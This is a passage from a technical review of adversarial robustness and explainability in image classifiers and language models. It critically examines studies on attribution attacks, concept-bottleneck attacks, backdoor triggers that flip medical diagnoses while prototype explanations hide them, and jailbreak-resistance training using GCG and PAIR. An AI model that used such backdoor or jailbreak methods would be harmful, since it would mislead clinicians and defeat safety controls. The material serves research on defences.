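| Faithfulness of integrated gradients, ImageNette | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The students saw plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. Adversarial training raised their trust by about one point out of five, but the faithfulness of this kind of map on the same datasets fell by 0.01 on one and rose by 0.03 on the other. The maps therefore became much more convincing without becoming much more faithful. Integrated gradients did become more faithful on two of the three datasets. The faithfulness test is also imperfect here because it compares different networks, and a network that is sensitive to missing pixels will lose accuracy quickly whatever the map shows.

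The "smoothing" in the last column is a small addition to the network that blurs the values in an early layer and adds the result back to the originals. This suppresses abrupt changes between neighbouring positions. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed one easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from plain adversarial training and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. Some described the maps from plain adversarial training as sharp but incomplete, as one would expect if the training favours sparse gradients.

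Recognisable gradients also help attackers recover private training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a classifier's gradients to reconstruct images resembling the classifier's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust classifiers generally gave these attacks more recognisable gradients to follow and leaked more. A hospital that trained a robust classifier on patients' scans might therefore get clearer maps but put its patients' privacy at greater risk.

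### Training for small gradients

If robust networks have cleaner gradients, cleaning up a network's gradients might make it more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez, who also co-wrote *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried this with gradient regularisation. This method adds a penalty to the loss for the size of the gradient at every pixel, so nobody has to mark which parts of the image are irrelevant. They reported that networks trained this way resisted attacks better and had more coherent gradient maps.

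The method has a simple justification. If an attacker can change each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss rises by roughly

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so a smaller gradient should mean less damage, and the training program does not have to search for attacks. But this estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the attack. A deep network's loss can be nearly flat at the original image and rise steeply a short distance away. Projected gradient ascent can often find such a rise, but if the flat region hides the gradient, the network may only look robust.

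Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, describe the original gains as resistance to transferred attacks, a weaker test. They retested gradient regularisation with a ten-step attack on eight sets of photographs. Robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 71.7% on one set and from 9.8% to 41.9% on another. On the other six, it never exceeded 16%, and on three of those it was lower than with ordinary training. Clean accuracy also fell sharply on some sets, from 79.1% to 45.6% in one case. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it well, so better results might be possible. Still, these results suggest that small gradients are an unreliable substitute for training on strong attacks.

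Training gradients to match human perception is a different aim from making them small. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ganz and colleagues, who trained classifiers to have gradients that approximately matched human perception and found that this increased robustness. Training for either robustness or readable gradients therefore seems to improve the other, although there is far less evidence on training for readable gradients than on adversarial training.

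Ordinary training constrains the gradient very little. In the two-pixel example, adding any multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to the score changes the gradient without changing the answer on any natural image. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone can arbitrarily change an ordinary classifier's gradients without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training makes this harder, because the attacks it trains on are calculated from the gradient. It would therefore be harder for a developer to hide what a model relies on.

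### Attacks on the map itself

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can change a network's attribution map without changing its prediction, by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. A doctor might see a correct diagnosis supported by a highlighted area of healthy tissue, and distrust the diagnosis.

This is possible because the gradient can change much faster than the output. Consider the score

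$$s = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001 \sin(1000\,x_1)$$

At $x_1 = 0$, the gradient is 2 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the map shows the first pixel as twice as important. If $x_1$ rises by 0.00314, less than one step on the 0–255 scale, the first pixel's gradient becomes zero and the map shows it as irrelevant, even though the score has risen by only 0.00314. A certificate that the prediction is stable would be correct, but it would not cover this change in the map.

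How much a gradient map changes when the image is altered depends on curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Bhusal and colleagues prove for a one-layer network that the change in the map is at most the maximum curvature of the network's output function, times the squared length of its weights, times the distance between the original and altered images. Adversarial training limits how much the output can change, which often reduces curvature but is not guaranteed to.

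Their experiments partly reflect this. When they added random noise to images without changing the prediction, the maps of ordinary networks deteriorated quickly, while those of adversarially trained networks deteriorated less. But random noise is a mild test of maps, as it is of predictions, and they did not search for the noise that would change the map most. A second measure compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs, and lower scores are better. Adversarial training worsened this score on all three datasets. For plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and the smoothing block lowered it to 11.8. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because the same change in the map counts for more if a robust network's outputs change less.

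Attribution-stability losses tackle the problem directly by altering each image during training and penalising the difference between the original map and the new one. One well-known version, IG-NORM, compares maps made with integrated gradients. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it improved robust accuracy on the same two sets of photographs as gradient regularisation, to 76.5% and 36.0%, but was slightly to clearly worse than ordinary training on the other six. A stable map therefore guarantees neither a stable prediction nor a sensible reason for it, since a network that always relies on the background can have a stable map of the background.

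### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen and colleagues tried to deal with all of this at once. Their method, EGAT, trains a network on attacks, keeps its maps stable and pushes those maps towards parts of the image that should matter. The loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{guide}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

The maps come from Grad-CAM, which works on a layer inside the network instead of on the pixels. It weights each of the layer's features by how strongly the chosen category's score depends on it, then adds up the weighted features and keeps the positive values to produce a coarse heatmap.

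$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. $L_{\text{adv}}$ deals with attacks. A program uses projected gradient ascent to find an altered image $x'$, and the term then compares both the outputs and the maps $\Phi$ for the two versions:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = D\big(f(x), f(x')\big) + 0.2\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x') \rVert$$

$D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. This part is very similar to the stability term in TRADES, except that the search is for the change that most raises the ordinary loss. The second part is an attribution-stability loss.

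$L_{\text{guide}}$ compares the map with a reference mask, which in earlier methods was usually an expert's outline of the object. Chen and colleagues avoid the need for such outlines by using a grayscale copy of the photograph. $L_{\text{reg}}$ uses a blend of two images from the same category. The network must classify the blend correctly and produce a map that is the same blend of the two original maps. $L_{\text{reg}}$ also penalises maps that highlight a lot.

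A grayscale image is a strange choice of mask because its values measure only brightness. Chen and colleagues argue that it captures contrast and outlines, which often correspond to objects. But suppose a black dog with a brightness of 0.1 is standing on snow. The penalty at each of the dog's pixels is about 2.08 if the map highlights the dog with a value of 0.9, but only 0.33 if the map gives it 0.1. The term therefore rewards the network for highlighting the snow instead of the dog.

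They tested the method on four collections of everyday photographs in five categories and on pictures of wildlife from four camera traps. The attack took ten steps with a limit of 0.02 per pixel value, about 5/255. The table compares EGAT with ordinary training, with the best of six rival methods on each dataset, and with a version of EGAT that omits the mask:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival | EGAT without the mask term | Full EGAT |
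|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 77.43% | 97.34% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 12.38% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 15.55% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Camera 38 | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Camera 43 | 16.37% | 18.42% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Camera 46 | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
| Camera 100 | 12.13% | 24.01% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

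The gains over the rivals are very large, but the rivals were not strong defences. They include gradient regularisation, IG-NORM and methods meant to help a network handle new kinds of photograph. The main comparison omits standard adversarial training and TRADES, the obvious methods to compare against. The version without the mask term is the closest to them, although it still includes the map-stability penalty and the blended images. It matches or beats the full method on six of the eight datasets and averages 1.6 points higher. When Chen and colleagues removed $L_{\text{adv}}$ instead, robust accuracy on LabelMe fell to 11.32%. Nearly all of the robustness therefore comes from training on attacks, and guiding the explanation slightly reduces it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who doesn't need explanations might reasonably leave the mask out.

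The attack also seems to have been weak. An ordinary network still classified 38.51% of the attacked Caltech101 images correctly, whereas a multi-step attack by Bhusal and colleagues left an ordinary network with 1.6% accuracy on ImageNette, even though its limit was one-fifth as large. The datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt the 98.23%. Chen and colleagues also tried three other attacks and larger limits. Two of those attacks also follow the gradient, one in a single step, and the third makes changes that fit the content of the picture. EGAT still did best in almost every test, but at the larger limits its accuracy on the camera-trap pictures fell to around 10–20% under the multi-step attack. Chen and colleagues did not adapt any of the four attacks to EGAT or use AutoAttack.

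The mask may lower robustness a little, and its effect on explanations was mixed. Chen and colleagues measured explanations in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the highlighted area, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and should be low. On Camera 100, for example, adding the mask raised comprehensiveness from 59.66 to 86.47, a clear improvement that shows the network depended more on the highlighted area. But it also raised sufficiency from 43.17 to 51.28, which means the predicted probability fell further when the network had only that area.

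Adding the mask improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight datasets and sufficiency on two, and worsened each on the rest. Compared with an ordinary network, full EGAT had better comprehensiveness on seven datasets and worse sufficiency on seven. Chen and colleagues suggest that the maps sometimes highlight parts of the object that matter less to the classification, such as a cat's paws instead of its face. Their conclusion that EGAT gives more faithful explanations depends on giving more weight to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency, and the mask accounts for little of the improvement in comprehensiveness.

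Chen and colleagues show heatmaps for three photographs of dogs, before and after an attack, and EGAT's heatmaps stay centred on the dog. They did not have people judge the heatmaps, and they give no overall figure for how far the heatmaps move, although stability was one of the method's main aims.

Better masks might make the idea work. In a test on photo collections the networks had not trained on, human-labelled masks raised clean accuracy from 46.59% to 56.80% on VOC2007 and from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09. But these masks bring back the need for human labelling, and Chen and colleagues do not report robust accuracy with them.

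EGAT also comes with a proof meant to show that it is more stable than ordinary adversarial training when the background changes. The proof bounds the change in the network's output by its sensitivity to the background and by how quickly its explanation can change. The bound is reasonable, but it applies to any network that meets its assumptions. EGAT does better only if training makes both quantities smaller, which the proof assumes. The proof also treats the explanation as the gradient with respect to the pixels, while the experiments use Grad-CAM.

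### Attribution-guided refinement

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use explanations to find a network's weaknesses and then train the network to avoid them. They first apply LIME to an ordinary classifier. LIME is a post hoc method that hides different parts of an image, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. Each part's weight in that model is its importance.

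They call a feature spurious if it meets any of three conditions. Its importance may be high although a separate, well-trained network does not support it, its gradient may be too large, or its importance may vary too much when the image changes slightly. The training program blanks out these features, penalises the network's gradient on them and trains it on single-step attacks. It then runs LIME again and repeats the cycle until the results settle. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after refinement, with limits on a scale from 0 to 1:

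| Images | Attack | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Single-step | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR10 | Single-step | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR10 | Multi-step | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR100 | Single-step | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR100 | Single-step | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR100 | Multi-step | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR10 with noise, blur or weather effects | Multi-step | 0.01 | 50.47% | 84.81% |
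| CIFAR10 with noise, blur or weather effects | Multi-step | 0.03 | 1.79% | 60.44% |

The refined network is clearly more robust than the original, but the experiment cannot show that LIME contributed, because the only comparison is with the original network. Training on single-step attacks without explanations would probably have produced some of the gain, and perhaps all of it, but Wang and colleagues report no results for that method. They also don't say how many steps the multi-step attack took.

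The results on damaged images are also odd. Under the same multi-step attack with a limit of 0.01, the refined network classified 84.81% of the damaged CIFAR10 images correctly but only 71.41% of the clean ones, even though noise and blur normally make images harder to classify. Perhaps the two tests used networks with different training, but Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. Its lower bound on the size of a successful attack assumes that the spurious features have no effect once training has made their gradients small. An attacker can still change those pixels, and in the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, weights of only 0.01 were enough to shift the score by 0.96. The bound could therefore overstate the network's robustness.

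Wang and colleagues describe interpretability and robustness as mutually reinforcing, but they give no score for the quality of the refined network's explanations, so their figures are evidence only about robustness. The method also depends on LIME correctly identifying which features matter, and they cite earlier work showing that an adversary can manipulate LIME's explanations.

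## Does an explainable structure make a model harder to attack?

A concept bottleneck or prototype model restricts what its answer can depend on, which could make it harder or easier to attack. A bottleneck discards details of the input that an attacker might exploit. But an ordinary deep network still computes the concepts, and an attacker who shifts a few of them can change the answer.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of image classifiers that reached opposite conclusions. It reports that Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, more accurate than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. It also reports that Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that the predicted concepts were often unstable under attack, and warned that an explicit list of concepts gives attackers a new target.

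Both findings can be true, because an attack can change a concept's value without changing the model's answer. The earlier bird model scores a species as 4 × (blue wings) + 1 × (yellow legs) − 2.5. With values of 1 and 0.9, the score is 2.4. If an attacker alters the photograph so that "yellow legs" drops to 0.1, the score falls only to 1.6 and the answer stays the same. Rasheed and colleagues, who counted correct answers, would record no failure here, although the explanation is now wrong about the bird's legs. If the attacker lowers "blue wings" to 0.2 instead, the score falls to −0.8 and the answer changes too.

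The result also depends on what the attacker can access. Someone who uploads a photograph controls only its pixels. Changing a concept value directly requires access to the running model, or to a screen where users correct its concepts. Replacing a model's prototypes requires control of the model file or its training.

### Attacks on the final answer

The best result for bottlenecks comes from *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025), which tested networks that rate film soundtrack excerpts for eight qualities, such as fear, tenderness and tension. The interpretable network first predicts seven musical properties, including dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and combines them in a linear layer. The attacker knows the network's parameters but can change only the input, a spectrogram that records the strength of each frequency over time. Each value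 can change by up to 0.001.

The attack increased the errors of the ordinary networks most. The interpretable network's errors rose about as little as those of two adversarially trained networks, although it had not been trained on attacked examples. Hoedt and colleagues also trained a network with the same seven-number bottleneck but without the musical labels. It was about as vulnerable to the attack as the other ordinary network, so a bottleneck alone is not enough to make a network robust.

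The interpretable network's robustness may not come entirely from the labels, however. They came with a second collection of 5,000 clips, while the emotion ratings covered only 360 excerpts, so the interpretable network learned from far more music than the other networks. The attack was also crude. Its step size was twice the permitted change, so at every step the program had to push values back to one of the two limits and could test almost nothing in between. A better-tuned attack might narrow the gap. The interpretable network also lost about as much accuracy on unaltered music as the adversarially trained ones. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ones, against 0.73 for the standard network and 0.66 to 0.67 for the adversarially trained networks.

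Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the conflict over images by separating two kinds of change. They used a program that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture by way of a layer of named concepts. Adding noise to the code changes the picture gradually. Flipping a concept from present to absent removes that feature from the generated bird. Both classifiers then receive the same new picture. The researchers flip concepts only in the picture generator, not in the bottleneck model's own concept layer.

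They compared an ordinary 50-layer network with a bottleneck model built on the same network, using only pictures on which the two agreed at the start. The table shows how often each changed its answer on pictures of birds:

| Change | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 in the code | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise of size 0.3 in the code | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise of size 0.8 in the code | 92.6% | 93.2% |
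| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model changed its answer more often at all nine strengths tested. But only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after a correction for the higher risk of a chance result across nine comparisons. On RIVAL-10, a set of pictures in ten easily distinguished categories, both models were almost unaffected. Even with 10 of the 18 concepts flipped, each changed its answer only about 6% of the time.

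The measure counts every changed answer as a failure, which is questionable for flipped concepts. If the generator turns a bird's blue wings brown, a good classifier should perhaps predict a different species, so some of the instability on birds may be correct behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the random changes with deliberate ones, using one of the gradient attacks from AutoAttack on the generator and classifier together. This table shows how often each model kept its original answer on birds:

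| What the attacker changes | Strength | Ordinary network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| The code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| The concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| The concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model resisted attacks on the code better than the ordinary network did, but it was worse at resisting attacks on the concepts. This fits the idea that a bottleneck filters out some changes and exposes the model to others. However, the ordinary network had done slightly better under random noise in the code, so even for changes to the code, the ranking depends on whether they are random or deliberate. Zhang and colleagues describe the deliberate attacks as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the models.

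Their suggestion that bottlenecks are most useful when the categories resemble one another seems premature. After they added ten similar categories to RIVAL-10, noise of size 0.3 changed the ordinary network's answer 8.0% of the time and the bottleneck model's 6.1%. With a different underlying network, the ordinary model did better, at 6.7% against 10.0%. The bottleneck also did slightly worse on the bird species, which are similar to one another too.

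On birds, a prototype model called PixPNet changed its answer more often than the ordinary network in all four tests. With noise of strength 0.10 in the code, for example, it changed its answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. Randomised smoothing did not consistently give interpretable models better guarantees either. On birds, almost no answers from the ordinary network or the bottleneck model had a guarantee against even one flipped concept.

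The study has other limits that keep it from settling the original dispute. All its pictures were generated, and its bird generator used only 15 concepts. Its bottleneck was post hoc, fitted to a finished network whose parameters stayed fixed. The sequentially trained models that did best for Rasheed and colleagues might behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also ran no standard pixel attacks. They showed that the answer can change with the kind of attack, but not which kind explains the earlier results. A bottleneck may therefore help on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it as a defence.

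### Attacks on the concept values

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, considers an attacker who can alter the concept values themselves. If a linear layer turns the concepts into an answer, this attacker can calculate the smallest effective change directly. Suppose the correct species leads its nearest rival by 1 point, and the two species' weights differ by 3 for one concept and by 4 for another. The smallest change that closes the gap has length

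$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = 0.2$$

and moves the two concepts by 0.12 and 0.16. Neither change would look odd on a scale from 0 to 1, but any further movement in the same direction gives the wrong species.

Sridhar proposes a stability penalty called SPECTRA, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards a large $d$:

$$-\lambda \log(1 + d^2)$$

The logarithm makes each further increase in distance worth less, so images that are already stable do not dominate the training. The results below come from a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species:

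| Weight of the penalty ($\lambda$) | Clean accuracy | Smallest effective change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

The paper's abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 points, but these figures come from different settings. The model that lost only 2 points reached 14.3, and the one that reached 4,250 lost more than 10 points.

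The largest figures cannot be real distances between concept values, because two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 are at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If a model gives different answers for two birds, its answer must change somewhere on the line between them, so the distance from either bird to the nearest change cannot exceed 17.7. Sridhar calls the figures "relative" without saying what they are relative to, so even 14.3, which is below this limit, is hard to interpret.

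The penalty can also work in an undesirable way, by making the concepts matter less. In the example above, suppose training shrinks the weight differences from 3 and 4 to 0.3 and 0.4, and raises a constant in the correct species' score to keep its lead at 1 point. The smallest effective change grows from 0.2 to 2 only because the concepts now matter a tenth as much. Such a model would also be ten times harder to correct, and the ability to correct mistakes is one of the main reasons to build a bottleneck. Sridhar does not test how the trained models respond to legitimate corrections.

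Stability in the concepts is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who can change only the pixels. Sridhar proves that such an attacker must change the image by at least $d/K$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network that computes the concepts. If $K$ were 100, a distance $d$ of 14.3 would guarantee only that the attacker must change the image by at least 0.143. The penalty does not limit $K$, and the paper does not measure $K$. Its only evidence from altered images is two photographs of albatrosses, which the ordinary model misclassified and the SPECTRA model classified correctly.

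Direct access to concept values is a strong assumption, because someone who can overwrite them inside a running model could probably overwrite the answer too. The danger is more realistic in a system that lets users correct these values. A dishonest user could change a few findings on a scan, get the diagnosis they want and leave a record in which the diagnosis seems to follow from the findings.

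### Tolerating a wrong attribute

Instead of trying to keep every concept stable, a designer can make the final step tolerate a few mistakes. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, do this with a kind of bottleneck model that has two parts. A neural network estimates the probability of each attribute of an image, such as its colour or shape. A probabilistic circuit, which is a learned model of how attributes and categories occur together, supplies the probability of each category given any combination of attributes. The plain version multiplies the two and adds up the results over all combinations $a$:

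$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid a)$$

Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and the only other sign is blue and square with an arrow. An attacker alters a photograph of a no-entry sign so that the network gives blue a probability of 0.9 but still gives the circle and the slash a probability of 1. The most probable combination is now a blue circle with a slash. No such sign exists, so the circuit has learned nothing useful about it. If the circuit happens to give this combination only a 0.3 chance of being a no-entry sign, the total probability of "no entry" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the model chooses the other sign.

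The robust version treats the blue circle with a slash as a misread no-entry sign, because it differs from a real one in only one attribute. It groups every combination within a radius $r$ of a category's known combinations, adds up the probability of the whole group and gives that weight to the category. Here the no-entry group receives 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the answer is right. Error-correcting codes repair a garbled message in much the same way. To keep the groups from overlapping, the radius depends on $d_{\min}$, the smallest number of attributes in which any two categories differ:

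$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min} - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The two signs differ in three attributes, so the radius $r$ is 1 and the model can tolerate one mistake. If the attacker also makes the circle look square, the result is closer to the other sign, so the model gets it wrong. Categories that differ in only one or two attributes have a radius of 0, so the model can't tolerate any mistakes.

The robust version differs from the plain one only in how it combines the same trained network and circuit. Chen and Zhao tested both versions on pictures of three or five handwritten digits to be added together, and on artificial faces and traffic signs. They chose the permitted combinations so that any two categories differed in at least three attributes. The attacker knew the attribute network and changed the pixels to make it predict chosen attributes incorrectly.

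All models had at least 98.5% clean accuracy. On the five-digit pictures, when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.11 (about 28/255) and targeted one digit, the plain circuit fell below 40% accuracy and the robust one stayed above 80%. With two digits under attack, the radius for this task, the robust circuit was up to 37 percentage points ahead of the best rival. Its lead tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than the radius.

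A larger radius does not help. When Chen and Zhao raised it to five, every group contained all possible combinations, so the picture had no effect on the model's predictions, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

The tolerant final step helped less on the other tasks. On faces, the plain and robust versions were almost equally accurate under attack. They were also similar on traffic signs, the most realistic task, and their lead over other bottleneck models disappeared as the limit grew. An attack on one attribute of a sign often damaged the others, so the number of mistakes exceeded the radius. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to use one attribute as a clue to another. For example, all diamond-shaped signs in the data were white, so it may have judged colour partly by shape. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced this spread of errors between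 attributes and restored the lead over the other models.

These attacks aimed to make the network misread attributes, not to produce a wrong final answer. An adaptive attacker would look for the easiest way to move the image into another category's group by causing such misreadings. Chen and Zhao prove that the circuit cannot magnify an attack, because the category probabilities can change no more in total than those of the attribute combinations, but the attribute network remains the weak point.

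The method also protects the answer better than the explanation. Under strong attacks, the network's accuracy on the targeted attribute fell to nearly zero, even where the robust model usually gave the right answer. A driver-assistance system built this way might correctly identify a no-entry sign but give "blue" as one of its reasons, although the sign is red.

### Attacks on the explanation a person sees

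An attacker with control of a prototype model can replace its explanation and leave its answers nearly intact. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, did this to ProtoViT, a prototype model trained to recognise birds. They replaced each prototype with the part of a car photograph whose internal values were most similar, then retrained the model for ten passes through the data. They also tried prototypes from 13 bird species that the model was never meant to recognise:

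| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best manipulated model recognised 85.7% of birds, though its explanations used car parts. One explanation matched a bird's eye with a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Others matched blue feathers with blue paintwork, which suggests that colour mattered more than body parts such as wings or beaks.

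A user would notice the cars but might not notice the wrong birds, because small patches of feathers from two species can look alike. People tend to look for a resemblance once a system labels two patches as a match. A convincing match is therefore poor evidence that the model reasons as a person would.

A hidden trigger is more dangerous. Baniecki and Biecek retrained PIP-Net, another prototype model, to reverse its diagnosis whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image. They used bone X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, which the model labels benign or malignant. In one version, the diagnosis changes but training keeps the explanation close to the original. In the other, which they call a red herring, the explanation also changes and can include false evidence for the new diagnosis.

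On the network that was easiest to attack, the disguised trigger reversed 91.0% of skin diagnoses and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.1 points. The red herring reversed 97.3% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Other networks were harder to manipulate, especially on X-rays, where accuracy fell by up to 6.4 points and the attacks reversed between about 75% and 85% of diagnoses. The explanation sometimes highlighted the trigger, which would have revealed the attack.

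Reviewing the model's prototypes would not reveal the trigger, because the images used to display them do not contain it. A hospital that downloaded such a model could test its accuracy, inspect every prototype and find nothing wrong.

This attacker can retrain the model, so they have much more power than someone who can only alter a single photograph, and they could put a trigger in an ordinary network too. But people choose prototype models partly because they expect to see when the reasoning goes wrong. Here the explanation can hide the attack and give a false reason to trust the answer, so for this target the explainable structure may do more harm than good.

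Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottlenecks for secure applications instead. Labelled examples fix what each concept should mean, so an attacker cannot simply swap concepts as they swapped prototypes, and a reader can compare a name such as "irregular border" with the image. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and in March 2025 they knew of no attempt to hide a trigger in a bottleneck model. Concept leakage might make such an attack possible, since a trigger could act through differences in the concept scores too small for a reader to notice. If the concepts come from a language model, an attacker might also corrupt their names and labels before training begins.

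## How are language models trained to resist hostile input?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and writes its reply one token at a time. Developers usually make it resist attack by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. To prevent jailbreaks, for instance, they might use examples that pair harmful requests with refusals.

The training that works for image classifiers can't be applied directly to language models, because projected gradient ascent relies on small adjustments and an attacker who works with text has to change whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. GCG, a common automatic attack, therefore tests many substitutions, keeps the best and repeats.

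It is also harder to define what the model should do. A slightly altered photograph keeps its label, but a small edit to a sentence can change the right response. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is about computers, but removing "process" makes it a question about killing a snake. Two requests for the same harmful thing can also have no words in common. Developers therefore have to define what a model should refuse through examples, because they can't define it by how much the wording differs from a known harmful request.

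A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so training also has to include ordinary requests that the model should answer.

### Training on known attacks

The simplest method is to have people or other language models search for prompts that make the model produce unsafe output, write a safe reply to each one, and fine-tune the model on these pairs. Because the set of prompts is fixed, it does not adapt as the model's weaknesses change during training.

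Fine-tuning can make a model more resistant to one attack but more vulnerable to another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9%, but the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. The researchers also cite a case where adversarial training strengthened a hidden trigger instead of removing it.

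R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) generates new GCG attacks during training, as adversarial training does for image models. This takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues counted 2,565 forward passes through the model for a single attack and measured 26 minutes for one parameter update (*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, 2024). *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the amount of computation as the reason for using a different kind of attack.

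### Changing the word embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Continuous adversarial training changes these numbers instead of the tokens, so it can use projected gradient methods, which don't work directly on tokens. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real token, so a user couldn't type them.

Let $e$ be the embeddings of a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\tilde y$ a harmful reply. A search program finds the change $\delta^*$, within a limit, that makes the harmful reply most likely. Training then minimises

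$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid e+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid e+\delta^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely while the attack is present. The last term preserves the model's usefulness by training it on ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$. In this method, called CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues took ten steps per attack and let each token's embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary requests because it aims for a fixed improvement over the original model, which makes the trained model less likely to drift into refusing everything.

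Training a model with the R2D2 method took about 166 million passes through the model, 299 times as many as training with CAPO. CAT also required less computation than R2D2. The PAIR attack succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a comparable model trained with CAT, but it still often succeeded against two of the other CAT models. A small model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main comparison, though that comparison used only 40 harmful requests.

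Fine-tuning a model in the same way without the attacks gave no extra robustness, so the attacks were necessary. Taking one large attack step worked nearly as well as taking ten smaller ones, unlike with images. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the p-value they give, 0.0075, is what such a correlation produces with only four models.

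Why should training on impossible inputs help against real ones? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, answer this for a much simpler model. It has one attention layer without the usual non-linear steps, and it predicts a number from $N$ worked examples in its prompt. An attacker can change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If training allowed changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to the embeddings, the expected error under attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

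$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\varepsilon$ in training lowers this limit, although the attacker changes the inputs, not the embeddings.

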